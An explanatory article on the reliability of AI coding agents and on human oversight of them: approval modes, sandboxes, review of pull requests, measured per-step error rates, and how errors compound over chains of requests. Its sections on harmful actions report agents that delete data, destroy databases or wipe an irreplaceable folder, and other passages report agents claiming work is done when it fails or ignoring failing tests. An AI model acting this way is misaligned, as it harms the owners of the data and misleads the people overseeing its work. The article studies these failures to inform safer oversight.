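# When can AI coding agents act without human checking? Error rates, thresholds and how reliability is measured

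## What does it mean to let a coding agent act unchecked?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself in a loop. It runs commands, edits files, reads the results, and repeats until it has nothing left to do. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A language model on its own can only produce text. A surrounding program, called the harness, supplies tools that turn some of that text into actions on a real computer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can do anything a person can do from the command line.

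One request to a coding agent can set off dozens of actions. Checking every action takes up much of the time the agent saved, so people have begun to let agents work with less supervision. The amount of supervision varies a great deal, and "unchecked" can mean several quite different arrangements.

### One small job, step by step

Take an online shop that sells mugs. A discount code should take 10 percent off the price, but a fault in the program takes off 10 dollars, so a $12 mug sells for $2 instead of $10.80. The owner tells the agent that discount codes take off too much and asks for a fix. The work might go like this:

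1. The agent searches the shop's files for the word "discount" and gets back a list of matches.
2. It reads the two likeliest files.
3. It changes one line in the checkout file, then runs the shop's test suite. All 200 tests pass.
4. It writes a new test for the $12 mug and runs the suite again. All 201 pass.
5. It saves the changes to the project's history (a "commit") and opens a pull request.
6. It writes a closing message: the bug is gone.

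Each numbered item is a step, or one turn of the loop, which includes the model's reasoning, what it does and what comes back. An action is one thing the agent does to its environment, such as a search, a file edit or a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). These six steps contain nine actions, because some steps have two and the closing message has none. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a similar repair that takes four turns and five tool calls, counting each file separately. The error rate per step therefore differs from the error rate per action, even for the same work.

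The whole sequence of steps is called a run. A second run on the same request would probably take different steps, since a model's output varies between attempts, and it might fail where the first succeeded.

A test suite is the set of automatic tests that developers keep alongside a program. Each test runs some part of the program and compares the result with the right answer. In the shop, the 200 old tests passed after the repair, but they would have passed before it too, because none covered discount codes. As Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a passing suite shows only that the tested behaviour passed under the tested conditions. The new mug test is better evidence, but the agent wrote it, and an agent that has misunderstood the request can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test.

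The agent hands over its work in a pull request, a proposal to merge changes from one branch, a separate line of work on the code, into another, here the main version that runs the live shop. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a page that brings together the changed lines, the discussion and the results of automatic tests. The live shop keeps selling mugs for $2 until someone merges the change and releases it.

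### Where a person can check

A person can first check an action before it runs. In the mode that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends for sensitive work, Claude Code lets the agent read files freely but asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In the shop, the search and the two file reads would go ahead, and the other six actions would wait for the owner's approval. Looser modes require fewer approvals. One allows file edits without asking, and another, auto mode, has a second model check actions instead of a person. The loosest mode, which Anthropic reserves for isolated environments, lets almost everything run, but Claude Code still never automatically approves a command to delete a critical folder.

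In OpenAI's (2026) account of how its own staff use Codex, whether an action needs approval depends partly on where it takes effect. The agent works inside a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and it requests approval when an action would cross that boundary. A separate reviewer model can answer many of these requests. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The boundary stays the same, and the model reviews the action before it runs, instead of a person.

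The next opportunity to check the agent's work is the review of the finished change before anyone merges it. A reviewer reads the changed lines, looks at the test results, and either asks for corrections or accepts the change. The reviewer sees the result of the run but very little of what the agent did to produce it. If the agent looked up real customers' orders in the live database along the way, the pull request might not show this. Some companies no longer require a person to review some of their changes. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that Vercel, which hosts websites, has an agent review and merge many pull requests in one large codebase. *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a similar practice at Intercom, which makes customer-service software.

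After release, people can still monitor the live system through error reports, sales figures and complaints, and roll back to the previous version if something looks wrong. Intercom cites this in defense of its practice, arguing that small, frequent releases make a problem easier to catch and reverse while the change is fresh in people's minds. OpenAI also logs requests, approvals and tool results so that its security staff can work out later what an agent did and why.

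Strictly speaking, a check examines an action or a change before it takes effect. Monitoring a live system happens afterwards, so it can only limit the damage. If a shop deploys a bad fix on Friday evening and the owner notices on Monday, it has already sold mugs at the wrong price all weekend.

A team can give up one of these safeguards and keep the others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), one team at Adobe lets the agent build web pages in auto mode, without anyone approving individual actions, and engineers then review the finished pull requests. Another company could have a person approve each risky command and let a program merge the result, and both might describe their agents as autonomous.

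The safeguards are poor substitutes for one another, though. Suppose that in the shop's fifth step, the commit accidentally includes a file containing the key to the shop's payment account. The approval prompt may show only a command to save all changed files, which looks harmless. A reviewer reading the pull request would see the key at once, but if the project is public, opening the pull request has already put the key on the internet. Reviewing finished work protects against bad code much better than it protects against actions that reach the outside world during the run.

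### Errors, failures and harms

Saving the payment key with the code is an error, meaning a wrong action. The per-action error rate is the share of an agent's actions that are wrong, given a stated definition of "wrong" and a stated set of actions. Changing either can change the rate. One of the agent's nine actions in the shop example was wrong, so its error rate was 11 percent. Excluding the three actions that only read files raises the rate to 17 percent.

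A failure is a task that the agent has not completed. Agents often make errors without failing, or fail without making an error. An agent may edit the wrong file, see a test break, restore the file and finish the job. Or it may take only sensible actions but reach its step limit before it finds the bug. When no one checks the work, the problem case is a silent miss, in which the agent reports the task as done although the work fails the tests that determine success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked, while success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

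An agent can cause harm even when it completes its task, for example by fixing a shop's discount code but making its payment key public. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat harm as a separate dimension with two parts: how often an agent breaks a rule it should respect, and how severe the consequences are. They weight violations at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, then multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations.

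Multiplying the violation rate by the average severity can give two very different agents the same score. Suppose Agent A breaks a rule in 5 out of 100 tasks, always at low severity (weight 0.25), so its score is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Agent B breaks a rule in only 2 out of 100 tasks, once at low severity and once at high severity (weight 1). Its average weight is 0.625, so its score is also 0.02 × 0.625 = 0.0125. Most shop owners would still much rather have A. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint because averaging can hide rare disasters.

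How severe an action is depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so a person can restore the old version. Anthropic warns that these copies don't cover databases, outside services or deployments (releases to a live system). Anthropic rated the harm in agents' sessions on a scale where 0 was a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

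Reversibility also depends on what surrounds the action. If the shop backs up its orders at 3 a.m. and the agent deletes them at noon, the owner loses nine hours of orders. Without a backup, the same command erases all of them. Jarmak also considers the blast radius, meaning everything a single mistake can reach before someone has to give fresh authorisation, and therefore argues for extending an agent's autonomy one class of action at a time rather than granting it to the agent as a whole. Restarting a service is usually easy to repeat or reverse, but replacing a password that many programs share can lock out the people who would repair the damage. Jarmak concludes that hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that an agent can replace passwords safely.

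### Putting numbers on success and on checks

The most common measure of an agent's success is pass@1, the probability that a single run succeeds. If the agent tries to fix the discount bug 100 separate times and succeeds 80 times, its pass@1 on that task is about 80 percent.

Researchers usually judge which attempts worked by running hidden tests, which are automatic tests that the agent cannot see. The shop might have three, checking that the $12 mug costs $10.80 with the code, that a $50 teapot costs $45, and that an expired code takes off nothing. In *SWE-sweep*, a bug-fixing benchmark, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a bug as resolved only if all its hidden tests pass and the project's original test suite still passes. At least one hidden test must fail on the unrepaired code, since otherwise an agent could succeed by doing nothing. Keeping the tests hidden takes care when the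 agent can write files anywhere in the project. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), the grading program waits until the agent has stopped, discards the agent's edits to any files the tests will replace, and then adds the tests.

A check's detection rate is the share of wrong actions or changes that it catches. A reviewer who stops 15 wrong changes out of 20 has a detection rate of 75 percent. A false alarm occurs when a check stops something harmless. Jarmak calculates that a check that wrongly stops even 1 percent of harmless actions will raise 10,000 false alarms in a million such actions. Suppose there are also 1,000 wrong actions, and the check catches 75 percent of them. A person then has to review 10,750 warnings, of which 750, or about one in fourteen, are real. That person might start clicking "approve" without reading.

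### Three questions

Whether to drop a check depends on three things. The first is how often the agent errs on single actions and how that rate changes over a long job, where there are more chances to make mistakes but also to notice them and recover.

Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of research on agent reliability, recommends a lower reliability bar for tools whose output people review than for agents acting alone. It lists coding assistants among the reviewed tools, but they belong there only while someone is reviewing their output. Once nobody is, the bar depends on how much effort a check takes and how much damage a mistake does. Below the break-even error rate, checking takes more effort than the damage it prevents would justify.

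Finally, ten clean runs don't show that an agent is good enough, though they would reassure most shop owners. An agent with a 1 percent chance of leaking the payment key on each run has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten runs without leaking it.

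## How often is a single action by a coding agent wrong?

In one large study, human annotators judged about 4 percent of an agent's steps wrong when it fixed bugs in existing software, and about 11 percent when it did command-line tasks. Perhaps one step in 1,200 was dangerous. These figures come almost entirely from models released in 2025, and a different definition of "wrong" would change all of them.

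There are three ways to measure how often a single action is wrong. People can read recorded runs and label every step. Researchers can restart a run many times from a given step to see whether that step lowered the chance of success. Or a company can have experts audit a random sample of the actions its agents took in real use. Most of the published data comes from labelling.

### Labelling every step

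*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark built from 2,518 agent runs. Of these, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 565 came from SWE-bench and its variants, in which agents repair real bugs in open-source projects. Agents analysed biological data in the other 102.

A step counted as wrong only if it met three conditions:

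1. The agent committed itself to something, in its reasoning or its action, instead of only reading.
2. The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, without hindsight.
3. It led the task away from any path that could still solve it.

In the mug shop example, rewriting the shipping calculator would count as an error if the agent had already read the line that handles discount codes, but opening the wrong file first would not. The annotators must have read the third condition loosely, as meaning a step in the wrong direction. Read literally, it would make recovery impossible, but agents still solved the task in 72 percent of the software-engineering runs that contained an error.

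Two annotators separately looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one.

Rahman and colleagues took the labels for many of the coding and command-line runs from an earlier dataset, described in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), then checked and standardised them. Li, Yao and colleagues had made the labels by tracing back from a failing test to the decision that caused it, with the correct solution at hand, which is hard to do entirely without hindsight. They had also removed successful runs of fewer than ten steps, which cut their collection from 5,284 runs to 3,326. Short successful runs are therefore scarce in the data, which probably makes agents look worse than they were.

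The overall rates in the table come from the study's step totals. In software engineering, 737 of 17,117 steps were wrong, compared with 6,257 of 57,622 on the command line.

| Traverse study | Software engineering | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| All steps that were wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Wrong, right after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong, right after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Runs with a mistake that still solved the task | 72% | 19% |
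| Failed runs whose last step looked correct | 70.7% | 87.6% |

Errors come in clusters because an agent that has misread a problem will issue a string of commands based on the misreading, and each can be labeled wrong separately. Command-line runs with at least one wrong step averaged 7.5 wrong steps. The error rate after a correct step, 3 to 5 percent, is therefore a better guide to how often an agent makes a new mistake.

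The labels also miss many failures. In half of the failed software-engineering runs, the annotators marked no step as wrong, so the step error rate doesn't measure how often the finished work is wrong.

### Other definitions give other rates

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also labelled Terminal-Bench runs, from the same five models as Traverse and two more. They found at least one error in 71 percent of successful runs, compared with 23 percent of successful command-line runs in Traverse. Traverse's omission of short runs can't explain the gap, since it should have raised Traverse's figure. Most of the gap probably comes from how errors are defined. Zhao and colleagues count any "problematic step event" as an error, even one that doesn't set the agent back.

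The measured error rate also depends on which runs are studied, because a collection with more failed runs will show a higher rate even if the agent is the same. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, a study of agents that search for information, annotators marked 17.4 percent of segments as wrong in failed runs and 6.3 percent in successful ones. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used only failed runs, from general agent benchmarks, and its three annotators labelled 381 of 1,373 steps (28 percent) wrong. Their agreement was only 0.538 on a similar scale, even though they had to give evidence for each error.

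Between them, the definition of an error and the selection of runs can move the rate several-fold.

### What happens after the first mistake

Across all of Traverse's domains, agents that made a mistake went on to solve the task in 30.5 percent of runs. In 38.5 percent, they never acknowledged the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake themselves in only about one run in seven.

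Software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake 76 percent of the time but usually recovered anyway, because a failing test or an error message led them to correct course. Command-line agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but mostly failed anyway. Within each domain, noticing made almost no difference to the recovery rate, which was 76 percent either way in software engineering and 18 versus 16 percent on the command line. AI judges decided whether agents had noticed their mistakes, and Rahman and colleagues treat the comparison between domains as tentative. Still, it suggests that a good test suite helps an agent more than noticing its own mistakes does.

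Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command did nothing and printed no error. The agent carried on as if it had worked, built an entire website in the wrong place, and got its first error message at step 23. Across their 1,184 failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16, so someone watching for error messages would typically have been about ten steps late.

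Failed runs also tend to end on a step that looks correct, so the end of a transcript is a poor place to look for failure. In Traverse, this was true of 70.7 percent of failed software-engineering runs and 87.6 percent of failed command-line runs. Part of this follows from the labelling, since a failed run with no steps labelled wrong necessarily ends on one labelled correct.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether six frontier models could read the transcript of a failed run and find the exact first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software-engineering runs, finding it in 26.8 percent, and GPT-5.5 did best on command-line runs, with 32.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 7.2 percent of the software-engineering runs. Early mistakes seem especially hard to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), which tests an automated diagnosis tool, reports 19 to 26 percent accuracy when the decisive error fell in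 the first fifth of a run, and 54 to 57 percent when it fell near the middle.

Deciding whether a run contains any mistake is easier, but the judges leaned strongly towards either flagging runs or passing them. GPT-5.5 flagged 82 percent of the faulty software-engineering runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32 percent of the faulty runs.

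Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs. Since most steps are correct, a model can score well by approving everything. To prevent this, they multiplied Scout's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong ones, so approving every step of a failed run scored zero on step labels. Scout located mistakes better than the large judges did. Using it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task gave 90.2 percent success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 81.8 percent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, the gain was smaller, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent. This method works when every attempt runs in its own sandbox, because choosing a different attempt would not restore a live database that a rejected one had deleted.

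### Restarting a run from each step

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a deeper problem with labels. Someone reading a finished transcript can't tell a step that caused the failure from one that merely accompanied it. Telling them apart requires rerunning the agent from an earlier point.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps that caused a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, to fail tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They took 47 failed runs, rebuilt the exact state of the computer at many points in each, and let the agent continue from those points repeatedly, 15,576 times in all. If the agent succeeds in half of its restarts from just before a step and in none from just after it, that step caused the failure.

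One run failed because a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts when restarted before the search, but in none of 32 when restarted after it.

Four AI judges had also marked the first mistake in each run. At 66 percent of the steps they marked, the chance of success did not drop. The two GPT-6 judges also found "mistakes" in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success did not drop at 5 of the 10 human-marked steps that the researchers tested. The human sample is small and comes from one person, but it suggests that many steps people call wrong do little harm to the task, which is a problem for the labelling studies.

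In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and in the other 17, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss.

A restarted agent may succeed by luck, so a fair test needs a comparison. In experiments on back-office tasks, Canale and Soulis (2026, *ReplayRCA*) replaced one action in a failed run and let the agent continue. They then repeated the agent's original action and subtracted the success rate that followed from the success rate after the replacement. The method also takes many restarts, 331 per run for Shen and colleagues, and it can't be used on a live shop because the customers can't be returned to their earlier state.

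It also does not give an ordinary error rate. If an agent solves a task 60 percent of the time, its chance of success can fall by only 60 percentage points in a failed run. Barring recoveries, at most three steps can each lower it by 20 points. Such steps can therefore make up at most about 5 percent of a 61-step run, the average length in this experiment, however careless the agent looks. Restarts also measure only whether the agent completes the task. Publishing the shop's payment key would not lower the chance of fixing the discount code, so this method would score it as harmless.

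### Counting only the actions that change something

Most of an agent's steps only look up information. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied simulated customer-service work for an airline and a retailer, and found that only 14 to 18 percent of steps changed anything, such as by cancelling a booking. They compared the number of changes in each run with the number in a successful run. Each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 55 to 92 percent in retail and by 87 to 96 percent for the airline, depending on the model. Each extra or missing read-only step cut them by 1 to 19 percent.

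A 96 percent cut in the odds would take an agent from a 75 percent chance of success to about 11 percent. But the measure counts changes regardless of whether they were right. An agent that cancels the wrong booking scores a perfect match if the successful run also cancelled one. Mistakes are also easier to correct in coding, since an agent can edit a file five times and end up with the right version.

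Shen and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this. In their coding runs, the most damaging step was a read 81 percent of the time and an edit only 6 percent of the time. Both findings could be true if agents form a wrong idea while reading and do the damage when they act on it. Cuadron and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm only the actions that change something, which would interrupt about one turn in six. With a coding agent, the user would then be checking the edits that do the damage, but the agent would have formed the wrong idea several steps earlier, and the edit may look reasonable.

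Leaving out the reads raises the error rate, as in the mug shop. About three quarters of the steps in Shen and colleagues' runs were reads. If the same were true of Traverse's software-engineering runs, and every wrong step were a change, the error rate would rise from 4.3 percent of all steps to 17 percent of changes. The real figure is probably lower, because Traverse also counts wrong decisions in the agent's reasoning. A company that requires approval only for changes should still expect the error rate among them to be noticeably higher than 4.3 percent.

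### Harmful actions

An ordinary error usually wastes time or leaves a bug. Rahman and colleagues searched separately for unsafe actions in all 2,518 runs, including those that solved the task, using a keyword scan and AI judges. Their main judge flagged 65. None was necessary for the task, 75 percent were irreversible, and in 97 percent the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwritten files (19), deleted data (17) and destroyed databases (13). In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

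The study gives no rate per step, but a rough estimate is possible. The command-line runs averaged 33 steps, the software-engineering runs 28 and the biology runs 10:

1,851 × 33 + 565 × 28 + 102 × 10 ≈ 78,000 steps

65 ÷ 78,000 ≈ 0.08 percent, or about one step in 1,200

That works out to one unsafe action for every 39 runs. If only a quarter of the steps changed anything, about one change in 300 was unsafe. Ordinary errors were roughly a hundred times as common as unsafe actions, occurring in about one step in 11 across the coding and command-line runs.

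The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Two AI judges disagreed about how many solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, with counts ranging from 3 to 14. The agents also worked on benchmark tasks in isolated environments. A real company's computers contain more of value that an agent could destroy, but the company may also keep backups and limit the agent's permissions.

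The two rates don't necessarily rise and fall together. The annotators had marked 54 percent of the unsafe actions as correct steps. Clearing a full disk is a sensible way to get a program running again, but it can delete weeks of work. A model that makes half as many ordinary errors might therefore delete just as many files, so anyone deciding whether to drop a check needs to know both rates.

Auditing a random sample of real actions would be the most direct way to measure how often they are wrong. The sample would reflect the jobs people give their agents and the permissions those agents have. Rahman, Shen, Zhao and their colleagues all used benchmark tasks, so their figures lack this advantage. Auditors of real work, however, have no hidden tests to check against, and often can't know whether the owner wanted an action, such as deleting old orders. A sample of 1,000 steps can also miss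 rare harms, just as ten runs can.

### Newer models

The coding and command-line runs in Traverse came from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2-Instruct, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer errors on the same tasks, but people also give them harder tasks.

Recent studies of the newest models mostly evaluate the finished work. In *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 28 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, each rewrote 30 programs to run on graphics chips. A separate agent then looked for bugs in the solutions that had passed the automatic tests, and 28 of those solutions, out of at most 840, turned out to be faulty. This count doesn't show how many wrong steps the models took in writing those programs.

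Error rates per step would also be hard to compare across the newest models, because the models take such different numbers of steps to do the same work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and scored 63.7, while Claude Opus 5.5 took 160 and scored 67.3. If each made five mistakes in a typical run, the error rate per step would be about 15 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 3 percent for Opus 5.5, although a person would have the same number of mistakes to fix.

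## How do small errors add up over a long job?

A coding agent can finish a long job without being almost perfect at every step, because tests and error messages let it recover from many of its mistakes. The lasting damage comes from mistakes that nobody notices. In one large experiment, agents completed about 95 percent of programming requests that came one at a time, but only 51 percent of 20-request projects.

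### If every error were fatal

Suppose an agent has the same chance, e, of making an error at every step, each step's outcome is independent of the others, and a single error fails the whole job. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − e. The chance of getting two right is (1 − e) × (1 − e), and the chance of getting all n steps right is:

success = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1 percent, the agent would finish 90 percent of 10-step jobs, 61 percent of 50-step jobs and 13 percent of 200-step jobs. Turning the formula around gives the highest error rate that still allows a chosen rate of success:

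e = 1 − success^(1/n)

| Steps in the job | Error rate for 50% success | For 90% success | For 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.4% | 0.53% | 0.050% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 0.21% | 0.020% |
| 200 | 0.35% | 0.053% | 0.0050% |

When the target success rate is high, the acceptable error rate per step is roughly the acceptable share of failed jobs divided by the number of steps. A team that can accept failure in 1 percent of 50-step jobs needs an error rate of about 0.02 percent per step, or one error in 5,000 steps. Raising the success rate from 90 to 99 percent requires cutting the error rate per step about tenfold, whatever the length of the job.

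The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied had much higher error rates. In software engineering, they made a new mistake on 3.0 percent of steps, and their runs averaged 28 steps. The formula, which treats any mistake as fatal, gives a success rate of 0.97^28, or 43 percent. But the agents solved the task in 72 percent of the runs that contained a mistake.

### Errors that come in bursts

Errors aren't independent either. In the same data, an agent that had just made a mistake went wrong again on the next step 40.4 percent of the time. A slightly better model therefore has two states, on track and off track. The agent starts on track and has a 3.0 percent chance of going off track at each step. Once off track, it has a 59.6 percent chance of getting back at each step.

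Over a long run, the agent leaves the track about as often as it returns:

share on track × 0.030 = share off track × 0.596

In this model, the agent is therefore off track for 0.030 ÷ (0.030 + 0.596) = 4.8 percent of its steps, in bursts that average 1.7 steps. The 4.8 percent figure is close to the 4.3 percent of steps that the annotators marked wrong. For command-line work, where the two rates were 5.3 and 58.1 percent, the model gives 11.2 percent and the annotators marked 10.9 percent.

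The model is much worse at predicting success. It predicts that the agent will be on track at the last step in about 95 percent of software-engineering runs and 89 percent of command-line runs, but command-line agents solved only 19 percent of the tasks in which they had made a mistake. This is because returning to sensible steps doesn't undo the damage. For example, an agent that deletes a file it needs and then works carefully without it is off track for only one step, but it still fails the task.

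Including the chance that a burst of errors does lasting damage fixes this. That chance has to be about one in five in software engineering to match the 72 percent, and about two in three on the command line to match the 19 percent. These estimates are rough because they treat every failure in a run that contained a burst as caused by a burst.

With this correction, the original formula works if e counts only the errors that nobody repairs. In software engineering, that is about a fifth of 3.0 percent, or 0.6 percent per step, so the predicted success rate for a 28-step job is 0.994^28, or about 85 percent. The true rate would be lower, because agents also failed many runs in which the annotators found no mistake. An agent can become reliable over longer jobs by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. Halving the share of bursts that are fatal helps as much as halving the number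 of bursts.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

The formula also assumes that every step is equally hard. Suppose an agent does many 20-step jobs, with an average error rate of 5 percent per step and no way to recover from errors. If every step is equally hard, it completes 0.95^20, or 36 percent, of the jobs. Now suppose half the jobs are easy, with an error rate of 1 percent per step, and half are hard, with 9 percent. The average is still 5 percent, but the agent completes 82 percent of the easy jobs and 15 percent of the hard ones, or 48 percent overall.

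The gap widens as jobs get longer. At 40 steps, the formula gives a 13 percent success rate, while the mixture of easy and hard jobs gives 35 percent. Anyone who extrapolates from an average error rate on mixed work to longer jobs will be too pessimistic.

Differences between steps within a job have the opposite effect. If each job has 19 steps that the agent always gets right and one that it always gets wrong, its average error rate is again 5 percent, but it never finishes a job. An average error rate is therefore of little use for predicting success on long jobs without some idea of where the errors fall.

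### Twenty requests in a row

The most detailed experiment on compounding uses whole requests instead of single steps. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduced BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. In the mug shop, a chain might begin with a request for gift cards, then refunds, then refunds on orders paid for with a gift card.

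Cuadron and Gupta looked for stretches of development history in which the developers had changed a program and its tests together, and turned each stretch into a request. The developers' new tests became the hidden tests, which had to fail on the old code and pass on their new code. The existing tests had to keep passing. A language model wrote each request from the hidden tests, the developers' commit messages and any linked discussion, without seeing the developers' solution. Models from three companies then had to agree that the request gave an engineer enough information. The developers had changed 73 lines of code for the median request.

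The agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, with no memory of its earlier work beyond the code and history it left behind. It can run the visible tests and write new ones, and it submits when it thinks it has finished. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for that request and all the earlier ones, but the agent isn't told the result. The next request arrives even if some tests failed, so the agent may build on its own faulty code without knowing it.

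Ten models each attempted every chain eight times, for a total of 22,400 attempts. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September.

| Measure | What has to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | One request, starting from correct code | about 95% on average |
| Requests within chains | The request's tests, plus anything still broken from earlier | 66–84%, depending on the model |
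| Chain completion (pass@1) | Every hidden test, after request 20 | 51% on average (39–67%) |
| Strict pass@1 | Every request when submitted, with no working test ever breaking | just under 40% on average (28–56%) |

The measure behind the 66 to 84 percent counts a request as failed if an earlier failure is still unrepaired, so it isn't a success rate for individual requests. An agent that breaks refunds at request 5 and never repairs them fails requests 6 to 20, even if it does all of them perfectly. The agent caused a new failure in only 8.6 percent of requests. In another 18 percent, it caused no new failure but left an old one in place.

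Cuadron and Gupta attribute the drop from 95 to 51 percent to the mistakes that agents miss. But if errors simply compounded over 20 requests, the rate would fall further, to 36 percent (0.95^20). Chain completion is higher because it depends only on the final state of the code, so an agent that breaks something at request 5 and happens to repair it at request 7 can still complete the chain. This happened in about one in five of the chains that broke.

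### Does the failure rate compound?

Strict pass@1 gives no credit for later repairs, so it is the right figure to compare with the formula. Depending on the model, an agent that had not yet failed had about a 3 to 6 percent chance of failing on each request. At those rates, the formula predicts a 29 to 54 percent chance of completing 20 requests without a failure (0.94^20 to 0.97^20), close to the measured range of 28 to 56 percent. For individual models, the formula overestimated strict pass@1 on the first attempt by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

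Some of this agreement is expected, because the formula uses failure rates from the same chains it predicts. The change in the rate along the chain is more informative. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate rose from 1.9 percent over the first five requests to 3.5 percent over the last five. For GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 3.3 to 6.7 percent.

The chains varied in difficulty. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16 percent of them, and no model completed another 16 percent. If that were the only difference, the failure rate should have fallen, because the hard chains would have failed early and left the easy ones. Later requests must therefore have become harder, plausibly because every finished request adds features that the next one can break.

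Differences in difficulty also limit how much retrying helps. The models completed an average of 71 percent of the chains at least once in eight attempts. If each attempt had an independent 51 percent chance of success, that figure would be more than 99 percent. When two models both failed a chain, they first failed on the same request 45 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if the positions were unrelated.

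### What an unnoticed mistake costs

An agent might do worse on a chain of requests because its earlier code is messy or because that code is wrong. To separate the two, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of the starting code. One was written by the developers, and the other by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged only 1 percentage point lower on the agent's code, and the largest drop was 3.6 points. Correct agent code is therefore almost as easy to build on as human code.

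Next, they let agents continue from a silent miss, using five models and an earlier version of the experiment in which each chain was one long conversation. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so that the old mistake didn't count twice. The next request failed 22 to 30 percent of the time after a silent miss and 4 to 17 percent after a verified success.

That comparison exaggerates the cost, because mistakes tend to happen in difficult stretches, where the next request is difficult too. For three of the models, Cuadron and Gupta therefore tried the same requests again on the developers' correct code:

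| Failure rate of the next request | On the agent's code, after a silent miss | Same requests, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The unnoticed mistake still raised the failure rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, although for Claude Fable 5 the data are also compatible with no effect. The extra failures also appeared when the next request didn't touch the code from the missed request. Building on faulty code would not easily explain those failures, but the samples were small.

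Success rates also fell as unfixed mistakes accumulated. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5 percent of requests when nothing earlier was broken, 93.6 percent when one earlier request was still failing, and 78.1 percent when three or more were. These figures don't correct for difficulty, so they probably overstate the effect of earlier failures as well.

### Why agents don't notice

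The agents ran tests before 97 percent of submissions, but a passing run was almost no evidence that the work was correct. After a passing run, 8.3 percent of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.6 percent of all submissions. The agents were mostly testing what they had written, which could differ from what the request had asked for. They also sometimes ignored tests that failed. In at least 43 of 300 silent misses that Cuadron and Gupta sampled, the agent's own test output had shown a failure in a test that also failed in the later hidden check.

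Regressions, where the agent broke something that already worked, made up 44 percent of the first failures in chains. Of these regressions, 85 percent broke a feature from an earlier request in the same chain.

In one example, GPT-5.6 was working on cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are markers that a programmer writes above a function, in this case to turn it into a command. The agent made each one work alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. The agent had no memory of request 8, but it saw in the project's history that the decorators were brand new. It concluded there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote them. The new versions worked together, but two no longer worked alone. All 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, and the fault stayed in the code until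 the end of the chain of requests.

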